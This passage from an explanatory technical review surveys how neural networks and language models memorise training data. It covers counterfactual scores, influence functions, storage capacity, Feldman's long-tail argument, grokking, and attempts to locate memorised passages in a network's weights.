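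### Why the score and the extraction test disagree

A model is more likely to recite a passage that appears often in its training data, but the counterfactual score of such a passage is low. Suppose 40 documents contain the same quotation and each model trains on a random quarter of all documents. If a model's training data leaves out one of the 40, the chance that it also leaves out the other 39 is 0.75³⁹, or about 1 in 75,000. Almost every model trained without that document has therefore still trained on the quotation, so the score is near zero even if all the models can recite it. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates.

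A researcher could leave out all 40 documents and score them as a group, but would first have to find every fuzzy duplicate as well.

Conversely, a counterfactual score can reveal memorisation that an extraction test misses. The report about the Texas student scored 0.28, so training on it let models predict another 28% of its tokens. A model can improve that much and still get a token wrong every few words, and so fail an exact-match test. The score also filters out guessable text, because models can predict such text without training on it.

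A high extraction rate and a low counterfactual score don't contradict each other. Extraction matters more for copyright, since a publisher doesn't care how many copies of the book the model saw. The counterfactual score is more relevant for private information that appears in a single document, although it doesn't show that anyone could extract that information.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

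Training a model with billions of weights 400 times is too expensive. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from a single trained model. (Another cheap stand-in is the curvature of the loss around the input.)

The idea is easiest to see with one weight. Training on N examples has brought the weight to the bottom of a valley in the average loss, where the curvature is h. Example x alone would prefer a different value, so its own loss has a slope g there. Without x, the bottom of the valley moves by about

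shift = g / (h × N)

Multiplying the shift by the slope of the loss on some text, the query, gives the change in the query's loss. With 1,000 training examples, a slope of 2 for x and a curvature of 0.5, the weight moves by 0.004. If the slope for the query is 3, the query's loss rises by 0.012. Using x itself as the query estimates how much the model's loss on x depends on having trained on x.

In a real network, each slope becomes a list with one entry per weight, and the curvature becomes a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights. The calculation has to invert this matrix. K-FAC makes this feasible by replacing each layer's part of the matrix with a combination of two much smaller matrices. Researchers also add a constant, called damping, to the curvature because the matrix may otherwise have no inverse.

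Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared the estimates with actual retraining. They matched well for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has only one valley, but poorly for neural networks. Three differences explained most of the mismatch:

- A network retrained from scratch may end up in another valley, while the formula assumes that it stays in the same one.
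- Damping holds the weights close to their current values.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with x.

The errors from treating the change as linear and from inverting the matrix only approximately were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate, fairly accurately, how the trained network would change if x counted for less but the network's predictions and weights otherwise stayed close to their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for large language models, as does *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) in a study of how models learn grammar. An influence score is therefore not an estimate of counterfactual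 memorisation, although it can help to find examples worth testing.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how often these scores pick out the right examples in language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. They then took questions that only the first model got right and checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest.

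Results were best for sentences such as "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the figure was at most 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact (such as Paris and France) with one training corpus, and 26% with Wikipedia. Most of the others were still related, and with the K-FAC method on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two parts. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three methods tested, and the one that ignored curvature was the weakest. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs may have affected the results.

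Facts were also hard to remove. Removing the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact lowered accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supports by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The filter may have missed some relevant sentences, and a model can sometimes infer an answer from related facts. Either way, much of these models' factual accuracy didn't depend on an identifiable set of sentences, let alone a single one.

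### How many bits can a model hold?

*How much can language models memorize?* measures the total amount of information a model stores, in bits. Adding up counterfactual scores doesn't give this total. If a model assigns probability p to a text, encoding the text with that model takes −log₂ p bits, so memorising the text reduces the number of bits. Learning the language in general also reduces it, and the two effects are hard to separate.

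*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) separates memorisation from generalisation using an artificial language with six-word sentences and a 60-word vocabulary. Someone who knows nothing about the language needs 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits, to encode each sentence. The grammar allows two million sentences, all equally likely, so someone who knows only the grammar needs log₂ 2,000,000, or 20.9 bits. If a trained model needs 12 bits for a sentence, the 8.9 bits it saves beyond knowing the grammar must come from having memorised something about that sentence.

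Because nobody has a complete grammar of real text, researchers use a reference model to represent the population that the training data came from, and count only the bits that the trained model saves beyond it. *How much can language models memorize?* calls this saving unintended memorisation. The result depends on the reference model, because any general pattern it misses counts as memorisation.

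Random strings avoid the problem because they contain no patterns to learn, so every bit saved is memorised. As the amount of random training data grows, the total saving rises until it levels off at the model's capacity, which the study measured at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style transformers. Across all its experiments, the study trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights.

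With ordinary text, the study found that models memorised more as the dataset grew, until they reached capacity. With still more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise. Wang and colleagues dispute that models memorise first. In their experiments, training sentences and new grammatical sentences became easier to predict at the same rate early on, down to the 20.9 bits that the grammar justifies. The larger models memorised the training sentences only later, and they then got worse at predicting new ones. The two results may both be right, because Wang and colleagues followed models through training on a fixed dataset, whereas the capacity study compared datasets of different sizes. A model could learn general patterns first during training and still memorise less when it has more data.

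### What this means for a large model

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can hold about 29 gigabits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers may train a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves an average of about one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens.

Storage on this scale has to be selective. Suppose each token takes 3 bits to store beyond what a reference model can predict. The full capacity would then hold 9.6 billion tokens word for word, or 0.06% of the training data, with no room for anything else. That is still 96,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. One such book would take up only about a millionth of the capacity of Llama 3.1 70B, the model that reproduced an entire Harry Potter book. A model can therefore recite whole books even though it stores almost nothing about the average token.

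Storing even thousands of books would barely lower the average training loss, because a saving of 0.002 bits per token reduces it by only about 0.0013 nats.

Each model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had 112 million weights. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 400 million bits, or about 770 bits for each of the 524,000 documents in its training subset. If a document averages 500 tokens, that is about 800 times the capacity per token of the 8-billion-weight model. The experiment's finding that most documents left some trace is therefore unlikely to hold for large models that see most of their data once or a few times.

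The figure of 3.6 bits per weight may not hold exactly for an 8-billion-weight model. Such a model is more than five times as large as the largest in the capacity study, and its weights also have to encode grammar, reasoning and other general skills, which random strings don't require. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated a capacity of 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of the USA, even after rounding the weights to 8 bits. That would be 16 gigabits for the 8-billion-weight model. Their measure counts facts that the model can use in other tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for random strings. Gan and colleagues cite another study in which the number of facts a model could hold grew in proportion to its size, which supports scaling the estimates up. That number also depended on how many times the model passed through the data,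 so a model that sees most text once may never fill its capacity.

Storage must be selective despite this uncertainty. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights can hold at most 128 gigabits of information, which is still less than 0.01 bits per training token.

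## Why do networks that generalise also memorise?

Modern classifiers often label 95–100% of their training examples correctly but only 50–80% of new ones, so they must have stored many labels that their general rules can't predict. Large models do this even though they have room for only a tiny part of their training data and could use that room for general rules. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a learner has to memorise to reach the best possible accuracy, because so many kinds of example are rare.

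### What a single example is worth

Feldman divides the data into subpopulations, such as pictures of one bird species from one angle. In a long-tailed distribution, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set contains many singletons, which are examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation.

Whether a singleton is worth memorising depends on how often its subpopulation will appear again. With n training examples, a subpopulation with frequency 1/n appears about once in the training data and about once in the next n inputs. A subpopulation with frequency 1/n² will probably never appear again. A learner with one example of each can't determine which subpopulation is more frequent.

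In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data come from n/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/n, and the other half from n²/2 subpopulations with frequency 1/n². If n is 10,000, about 1,840 of the more frequent subpopulations and nearly 5,000 of the rarer ones appear exactly once. A learner that ignores these single examples and guesses between two labels will get half of the future inputs from the 1,840 subpopulations wrong. Those subpopulations make up 18.4% of future inputs, so guessing adds 9.2 percentage points to the learner's error. Memorising the labels of the rarer subpopulations gains almost nothing, but the learner can't tell which examples come from the more frequent ones, so it does best by memorising them all.

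Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound on the average error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × number of singletons the learner gets wrong

Here τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once among n examples. If α stands for the frequency of a subpopulation, then

τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over all subpopulations. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of appearing exactly once, so τ is an average frequency that gives more weight to subpopulations likely to produce a singleton. In the example above, it is about 0.27/n.

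Many real datasets roughly follow Zipf's law, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. If 50,000 subpopulations follow this law and there are 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. A learner that guesses the singletons' labels at random from ten options gets 90% of them wrong, so its error is about 7 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9) above the optimum of about 15%.

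### Where the argument holds

The theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know the frequencies in advance. Fitting a singleton requires memorisation only if the learner can't work out its label from the other examples. The theorem also requires that fitting the singleton changes the model's predictions on the rest of its subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. A classifier that changes its predictions only in a tiny region around one mango fits that mango but doesn't classify other mangoes any better.

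A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training example, has this property when each subpopulation forms a tight cluster. Feldman also proves it for some linear classifiers whose inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples. For neural networks, he argues from their resemblance to these methods. Feldman and Zhang's subset experiments later supported his argument, since removing memorised pictures from the training set mainly reduced accuracy on similar test pictures.

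Differentially private training provides more evidence, because it strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model and so prevents it from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites results in which private training lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. In related experiments, the private models' extra mistakes were mostly on unusual examples. But private training also adds random noise, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

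In an earlier experiment that seemed to contradict the theory, some regularisation techniques made networks worse at fitting random labels but hardly affected their accuracy with true labels. The researchers concluded that learning doesn't need memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of these networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly but reached at most 78% accuracy on test data, so they were still memorising.

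The benefit of memorising disappears when every subpopulation is either common or extremely rare, with none at a frequency near 1/n. A learner can then ignore every singleton with almost no increase in error.

Noise reduces the benefit too. When labels may be wrong, Feldman multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a margin, which is how much more likely the observed label is to be correct than any other label. If a random label replaces the true one in 20% of cases, the margin is at least 0.8, and memorising still helps. If every label is random, the margin is zero, so memorising has no benefit. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels anyway, so usefulness can't be the only reason networks memorise. Memorising a wrong label can increase error if the subpopulation has many other examples that reveal the right one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization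 and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising errors may lower accuracy when the noise rate is high.

Another survey, *SoK* (2023), points out that useful and useless examples can have equally high memorisation scores. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 experiment, at most 6% of the high-scoring training pictures strongly influenced a test picture, though a larger test set would contain matches for more of them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features, a benefit that a search for similar test pictures could miss.

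Duplicated text is a different kind of exception. The full theorem assigns an even larger penalty to missing an example that appears 40 times, because it will probably appear again. But a repeated quotation reappears word for word, so storing it improves the test score without helping the model with any other text.

### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Feldman's theorem explains why memorising can help, but not how the same weights can store both a rule and its exceptions without the two interfering. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this question in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically.

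Each input is a list of d random numbers. A hidden rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and the label is +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. For a fraction ε of the training examples, called facts, a coin flip decides the label instead. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. Farné and colleagues measure how often the learner disagrees with the rule on new inputs and how many of the facts it gets wrong.

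During training, facts are indistinguishable from noise. If 10% of the examples are facts with labels set by coin flips, and the rest follow a rule, about half of the flips will agree with the rule by chance, so about 5% of all labels will contradict it. Whether memorising the facts counts as knowledge or as overfitting depends on what the model is later used for.

A linear classifier, which has one weight per input number, can't both learn the hidden rule and memorise the facts well. If its weights match the rule exactly, it gets half of the facts wrong, and adjusting the weights to fit the facts moves them away from the rule.

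Farné and colleagues compare it with kernel methods, which predict a label from the similarity between the new input and each training input. Many of these methods are equivalent to an extremely wide network that trains only its last layer. The similarity ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For their results, it is enough to consider a kernel with two parts:

K(ρ) = a × ρ + b × ρ²

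With 10,000 numbers per input, two unrelated inputs typically have a similarity ρ of about ±0.01, so ρ² is about 0.0001. For identical inputs, both ρ and ρ² are 1. The first part lets every training example contribute a little to every prediction, and these contributions add up to the rule. The second part is negligible unless a training input appears again, so it can correct the answer for that input and leave other predictions almost unchanged. Each fact then affects only a very small region of inputs.

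The split of capacity depends on the ratio of b to a and on the strength of the penalty on large weights. When the method minimises squared error, the best ratio is

b / a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This ratio is 0.94 if 10% of the examples are facts and 5.3 if half are, regardless of the amount of training data. At this ratio, the method needs almost no penalty, recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. If b is larger, it still recalls every fact but learns the rule less accurately.

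If b is too small, the method needs a penalty to learn the rule well, but the penalty keeps it from memorising some of the facts. The best penalty equals the amount by which b falls short. Plausibly, both keep the random labels from distorting the rule, b by storing the facts separately and the penalty by leaving some of them unlearned.

With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the best ratio gives perfect recall and an error of 20.84% on new inputs. No method could get below 20.08%. A linear classifier can also reach 20.84%, but only by getting many facts wrong.

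The gap to the best possible method widens with more data. Halving the error takes about twice as many examples with the best possible method and about four times as many with these kernel methods. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can learn the rule at the faster rate and still memorise the facts.

They also trained networks on 6,144 real pictures, with cats labelled +1, dogs labelled −1, and 1,228 cars labelled at random. After training each network, they froze everything except its last layer and refitted that layer with penalties of different strengths. The baseline was a two-layer network whose first-layer weights had stayed random. At the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs, this network got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. A four-layer network that had learned its own features got every car label right at its own best penalty.

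Training can therefore produce features that serve both purposes, although the experiment doesn't show that the extra layers were the reason. The cars also look nothing like cats or dogs, which may have made it easy to keep the facts apart from the rule, whereas irregular verbs look much like regular ones.

A network may not need a clever training method to learn a rule while also fitting wrong labels. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) considers a network picked at random from all those of a given size that fit every training label. If a much smaller network can compute the true labels, the random network will probably generalise, because the small network fits inside the large one in more ways than there are to fit the labels without learning the rule. To cover wrong labels, the proof adds a component to the small network that produces a narrow spike at each mislabelled example. With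 enough data, the bound on the error is roughly the large network's width times the share of wrong labels. For a width of 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

### Grokking: memorising first, generalising later

A network can also memorise its training data and later replace the memorised answers with a rule. On small tasks, some networks fit their training data perfectly but do badly on test data. After much more training, their test accuracy rises to 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

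In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on 1,200 strings of thirty 1s and 0s to detect whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other 27 digits were irrelevant. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty digits. The weights on the irrelevant digits then shrank to almost nothing. Most weights changed gradually, but test accuracy rose sharply when the last connections to irrelevant digits disappeared.

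The weights shrank because of weight decay, the penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch as a competition between two circuits, or mechanisms inside the network. One memorises the training answers and the other computes the rule. Each produces logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, and higher logits for the right answers lower the cross-entropy. Training minimises

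cross-entropy + c × ½ × (norm of the weights)²

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm. Suppose the rule circuit needs a norm of 10 and the memorising circuit needs 20. Their cross-entropy is the same, but the penalties are 50c and 200c. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the memorising one. The network memorises first only because it learns the memorising circuit faster.

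Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation that replaced the two circuits with lookup tables. When they made the rule circuit less efficient than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When the network learned both circuits equally fast, test loss fell from the start.

The theory also predicts that memorising is more efficient than learning the rule when the dataset is below some critical size. A memorising circuit has to store every additional example, so its norm grows with the dataset, while the rule circuit can stay the same. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a dataset well below the critical size. Its test accuracy collapsed, which they call ungrokking. The theory predicts this even if all the examples in the smaller dataset fit the rule. Near the critical size, the two circuits were about equally efficient,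 and a network stopped at 83% test accuracy.

In these tasks, the rule covers every training example, so the memorising circuit adds nothing once the network has learned the rule. When the data contain exceptions, no rule circuit can produce them. From the efficiency argument, we would then expect the network to learn a rule and store the exceptions, but we can't tell from that argument whether the two occupy separate neurons.

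Whether a network groks depends on its settings. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the 1s-and-0s task. With too little weight decay, the networks kept memorising. With more, they grokked, and with still more, they generalised from the start. With too much, they learned nothing. In some settings, a network generalised, then memorised, and then generalised again.

What counts as a small norm also depends on how one parameterises the network. In another task, Pearce and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Weight decay led to generalisation only if they wrote at least one of the network's two weight matrices as a product of smaller matrices.

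Less is known about larger models. According to Pearce and colleagues, researchers had by August 2023 found grokking in tasks with images, text and tables, but only within certain ranges of settings. The idea that the largest models might grok many skills at different times was still a conjecture. Large language models also see most of their training data only once or a few times, so they don't usually go through the long period of perfect training accuracy in which small networks grok.

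### The storage cost of higher precision

Varma and colleagues compare solutions by their weight norm. Dmitry Vaintrob's forum post *The generalization phase diagram* (2025) instead uses the size of the smallest program that does a task within a given error. A plot of this size against the allowed error is called a precision-complexity diagram, where precision means loss precision. The post presents a heuristic model and reports no experiments on trained networks.

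In Vaintrob's example, a program reads a string of ten letters and must output 1 if the string starts with any prefix on a fixed list, and 0 otherwise. The alphabet has 100 letters, and the list has one prefix of one letter, 100 of two letters, 10,000 of three letters, and so on up to ten letters. No string starts with more than one listed prefix. One string in 100 starts with a given letter and one in 10,000 with a given pair of letters, so the prefixes of each length together cover 1% of all strings. A program that always outputs 0 is therefore wrong 10% of the time.

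| Longest prefixes stored | Additional prefixes to store | Remaining error | Strings covered by each additional prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | – |
| One letter | 1 | 9% | 1 in 100 |
| Two letters | 100 | 8% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three letters | 10,000 | 7% | 1 in 1 million |
| Four letters | 1 million | 6% | 1 in 100 million |
| Five letters | 100 million | 5% | 1 in 10 billion |

Each further percentage point takes 100 times as much storage, and each stored item applies to a hundredth as many inputs. A program with room for 5,000 prefixes would store all the one-letter and two-letter prefixes and about half of the three-letter ones, leaving an error of about 7.5%. Rules and memorised items differ here only in how many inputs they apply to. A two-letter prefix is an exception compared with a one-letter prefix, but a general rule compared with a complete ten-letter string.

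The table assumes that the program's developer can measure the error exactly. With D training examples, the program can always raise its training accuracy by 1/D by memorising one of them. If D is 100 million, that gain equals the gain from storing a four-letter prefix, which covers one string in 100 million. A five-letter prefix covers one in 10 billion, so storing it gains less. A rule that covers no more than one input in 100 million therefore raises training accuracy no more than memorising a single example does.

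Suppose a program stores all prefixes of up to three letters and then memorises the 7 million training strings that it still gets wrong. Its training error falls to zero, but its error on new strings stays at about 7%, because a random ten-letter string almost never comes up again. The cut-off of 1/D is also the frequency at which Feldman's singletons become worth memorising. Memorising helps in his case because of coupling, which means that a memorised example also affects predictions on similar new ones. This program lacks coupling, but a learner that gave new strings the label of a memorised string with the same first four letters could get some of them right.

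The same reasoning suggests why models reproduce duplicated text. A passage that appears 40 times in the training data takes up no more storage than one that appears once, but storing it reduces the training loss about 40 times as much, so it can be worth storing even when a unique passage isn't.

Vaintrob says real tasks differ from this one in several ways. Exceptions in language seem to follow power laws, so each halving of the error, rather than each percentage point, would multiply the storage by a roughly constant factor. A large language model also has perhaps millions of behaviours that overlap and interact, so its diagram wouldn't show a separate step for irregular verbs. Computing the smallest program is infeasible in general, so Vaintrob hopes to estimate the diagram by tempering, or degrading a network in a controlled way.

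Some efficient rules are also too hard to learn. In the parity problem, the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of digits contains an odd number of 1s. A short program can compute the answer, but training methods like gradient descent can't find that program in a reasonable time when the subset is large. The network that Pearce and colleagues trained had to find only three relevant digits out of thirty.

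## Are memorised examples stored in identifiable parts of the network?

A network can learn a rule and also store exceptions to it, and it may store the two in different weights. A developer who wants to delete a memorised passage and keep everything else needs the passage to be stored in separate weights. In this section, "region" means a part of the network's weights.

### What it takes to locate a memory

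A part of a network holds a memory only if removing it destroys the recitation and spares the model's other abilities. Researchers test this by ablation: they set the outputs of some neurons to zero, or replace them with an average, and run the model again. (A neuron is a single unit of a layer, which produces one activation from its own set of weights.)

An ablation can show that a part of the network is necessary for reciting a text, but that alone is weak evidence that the text is stored there. The last layer of a language model, which turns activations into token probabilities, is necessary for reciting any passage, but also for everything else the model does. The part must also be exclusive, meaning that other abilities survive its removal. A part is sufficient if transplanting it into a model that never trained on the text makes that model recite it. If a network stores a passage twice,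 each copy may be sufficient while neither is necessary, so removing one copy at a time would never reveal them.

High activation is not evidence of any of these properties. A neuron that responds to capital letters is very active while a model recites an announcement in capitals, but it is just as active on any other text in capitals.

The gradient (the slope of the loss for each weight) is a popular shortcut because a single calculation gives it for all weights. But it describes the effect of a tiny change, while an ablation is a large one. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero even if removing a weight would raise the loss sharply. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so it is −0.8 when p is 0.2 and only −0.01 when p is 0.99. A well-memorised passage therefore tends to produce small gradients throughout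 the network, including in the weights that store it. Gradients can suggest which parts to examine, but a researcher still has to intervene on those parts to find out what they do.

### A few neurons per mislabelled picture

Earlier studies concluded that image classifiers memorise in their last layers, because a network's internal representation of a mislabelled picture matched the wrong label only in those layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, using networks trained on small pictures, 10% of which had a random wrong label.

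In every layer, the 10% of pictures that were mislabelled contributed about as much to the gradient during training as all the other pictures combined. No layer stood out, so the gradients gave no evidence that the network stored the mislabelled pictures in a single place.

Maini and colleagues then reset one layer at a time in trained networks to its weights from earlier in training. The networks had learned fewer than 20% of the wrong labels in the first 30 passes through the data, but resetting the final layers to that stage barely reduced the number of wrong labels the networks reproduced. The layers that mattered for the wrong labels varied between network designs, and they also mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

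In a stricter test, they reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled pictures. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them. A failure in this test would prove less, because the retrained layer may have reached a different solution.

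Since no single layer held the memories, Maini and colleagues looked for individual neurons that did. For each picture, they searched for the neuron that mattered most to that picture's label and least to the labels of a random batch of others. They set that neuron to zero and repeated the search until the network changed its answer. In convolutional layers, they removed a whole channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the picture. Changing the network's answer took an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled pictures and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The critical neurons were spread over several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of picture.

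Removing the neurons critical to a mislabelled picture harmed performance on the rest of the training set less than removing those critical to a correctly labelled one. This would be expected, because a third as many neurons were removed.

The count of 5.1 neurons is evidence that memorised predictions are fragile, but weaker evidence that those few neurons store the memory. The general patterns a network has learned favour a mislabelled picture's true class, so the memorised label may score only slightly higher than the true one. Five neurons might then hold the whole memory, or many neurons might hold it and removing any five important ones might be enough to change the prediction.

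### Recited paragraphs in a small language model

Storing one label out of ten classes takes at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A 50-token passage at 3 bits per token takes 150 bits, so it may be harder to confine to a few neurons.

Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, looked for where memorised passages are stored in GPT-Neo 125M, a small transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Each head has its own weights for choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. The researchers compared 442 paragraphs that the model continued correctly for 50 tokens with 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten tokens right.

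Gradients were smaller overall for the memorised paragraphs, as the formula above predicts, but more of the gradient fell in the lower layers, those nearest the input. To narrow the search, Stoehr and colleagues calculated gradients for the combined goal of making a memorised paragraph less likely and leaving the predictions for non-memorised ones unchanged. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended mainly to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention to a token and the token's frequency. The researchers suggest that the model might use the rare words in a prefix as a signature to look up the rest of the paragraph.

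They then trained the model towards the combined goal but changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Ten training steps suppressed the memorised paragraphs more than changing all the weights did, and with less effect on other paragraphs. Changing a random 0.1% of the weights didn't work. Changing the weights with the largest gradients can therefore suppress a recitation, but this doesn't prove that the paragraphs were stored in those weights.

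The evidence for the attention head is weaker. Its preference for rare tokens appeared across the whole collection of paragraphs, most of which the model hadn't memorised, so the head may be just as involved in ordinary prediction. Stoehr and colleagues also tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and the results pointed to other components.

### Planted and natural memories

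It is hard to tell whether a localisation method has found where a network stores a memorised example, because nobody knows the location in advance. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used two benchmarks to test such methods. In the first, they wrote new information into a small, chosen set of weights, so that they knew its location, and checked whether each method could find those weights. In the second, they took sequences that a model had memorised in ordinary training, removed the neurons that each method picked out, and measured how much of the sequences the model could no longer recite.

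The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that three methods did well and that the two benchmarks broadly agreed. One method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value, so it captures the effect of more than a tiny change. The other two adapt techniques for pruning networks. No method could erase one memorised sequence and reliably keep the others, because the neurons it found were important for reciting that sequence but tended to serve several others too.

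A planted memory is also an easy case. The experimenters had confined it to a few weights, and ordinary training has no such restriction.

### How much of a recitation is ordinary prediction?

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training two copies of a partly trained Pythia model on the same data, except that they repeatedly inserted new passages into one copy's data. In the models with 160 million weights, the copy that had never seen the passages still correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens that the other copy recited. A removal method can't delete whatever produces those tokens without damaging general language ability.

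To see what the other tokens depended on, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's activations at one position of the prefix, in one layer, with activations from unrelated text. Some later tokens changed, but others depended on nearby grammar instead, as a closing bracket depends on an opening one. No single position and layer stored the whole passage.

They also tested whether activations were sufficient for recall by copying them from the model that had memorised a passage into its twin. Copying the last layer's activations made the twin produce the next memorised token in 85% of cases. But copying activations at any single layer very rarely made it produce four memorised tokens in a row.

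The transplants also show how far each layer's weights had become specific to the passages. For an MLP layer, Huang and colleagues compared three success rates. The rate p_out is for a transplant that includes the layer's output, p_in is for one that includes only its input, so that the twin's own weights must do the processing, and p_none is for one that includes neither. The share of the layer's effect that the twin's weights can reproduce is

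R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

If the rates were 60%, 40% and 10%, R would be 0.6. The measured R was above 0.5 for most MLP and attention layers, even though the twin had never trained on the passages. It fell to about 0.3 for the MLPs of layers 1 and 3 and the attention of layers 1 and 4. These low-layer components probably store more of what is specific to the passages, which fits the gradient pattern that Stoehr and colleagues saw in GPT-Neo. General weights still accounted for about a third of the effect in these four components.

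If a recitation relies on so many parts, deleting a few may disable one way of producing the text but leave others intact. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M with three removal methods, including the sparse training from Stoehr and colleagues and a method that removes neurons. They prompted each altered model with the original prefix and about 1,000 variants, which were longer, shorter or had a word replaced by a similar one.

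| Removal method | Tokens recited, original prefix | Best result, longer or shorter prefixes | Best result, similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights against the passage | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Training only the high-gradient weights | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Removing neurons | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The figures are averages out of 50 tokens. With the first two methods, the share of passages still extractable in full rose from 22% with the original prefix to 56% with the variants. Removing neurons worked better, but the model then often produced repetitive nonsense on the altered prefixes. Some increase is unsurprising, because the variants allow many attempts instead of one. But if any prefix makes the model produce all 50 tokens, the passage is still in the weights.

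### Lower layers or last layers?

Later work hasn't settled on one location. In a 2025 study, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced recitation and preserved performance by switching off attention in the highest layers, which seems to conflict with the evidence for low layers. Dentan and colleagues, who cite the study, argue that researchers need to analyse guessed and recalled passages separately to resolve this.

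The conflict may also come from the method, because an ablation anywhere between the stored information and the output can stop a recitation. Chen and colleagues converted the activations of intermediate layers into token probabilities. For both memorised and other text, the probability of the token the model went on to produce rose slowly through the early layers and jumped in the later ones. Ablating a late layer might therefore interrupt the output of information stored in earlier layers.

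Chen and colleagues also ablated attention heads one at a time in six families of models. They replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and compared the new text with the original recitation. For each passage, they listed the most important fifth of the heads. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads in both divided by the number in either. Two random lists would share 4% of all heads and together cover 36%, for an overlap of about 11%.

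| Model | Overlap, two passages of the same type | Overlap, two types of text | Heads in the top fifth for every type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 58% | 46% | 1.56% |
| Pythia 12B | 68% | 15% | 0% |
| StarCoder 7B | 97% | 14% | 0% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 97% | 22% | 1.37% |

Recitations of the same type of text depend on largely the same heads, and in the larger models different types depend on mostly different ones. Chen and colleagues think the few heads that matter for nearly every type may relate to memorisation itself. But they scored the ablations only on recited text. A head that handles program code in general would also matter whenever the model recites code, so distinguishing such heads from ones specific to memorisation would require repeating the ablations on text the model hadn't memorised.

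The distribution of important heads across layers was also similar within a model family but differed between families. A location found in Pythia may therefore not help with editing a model from another family.

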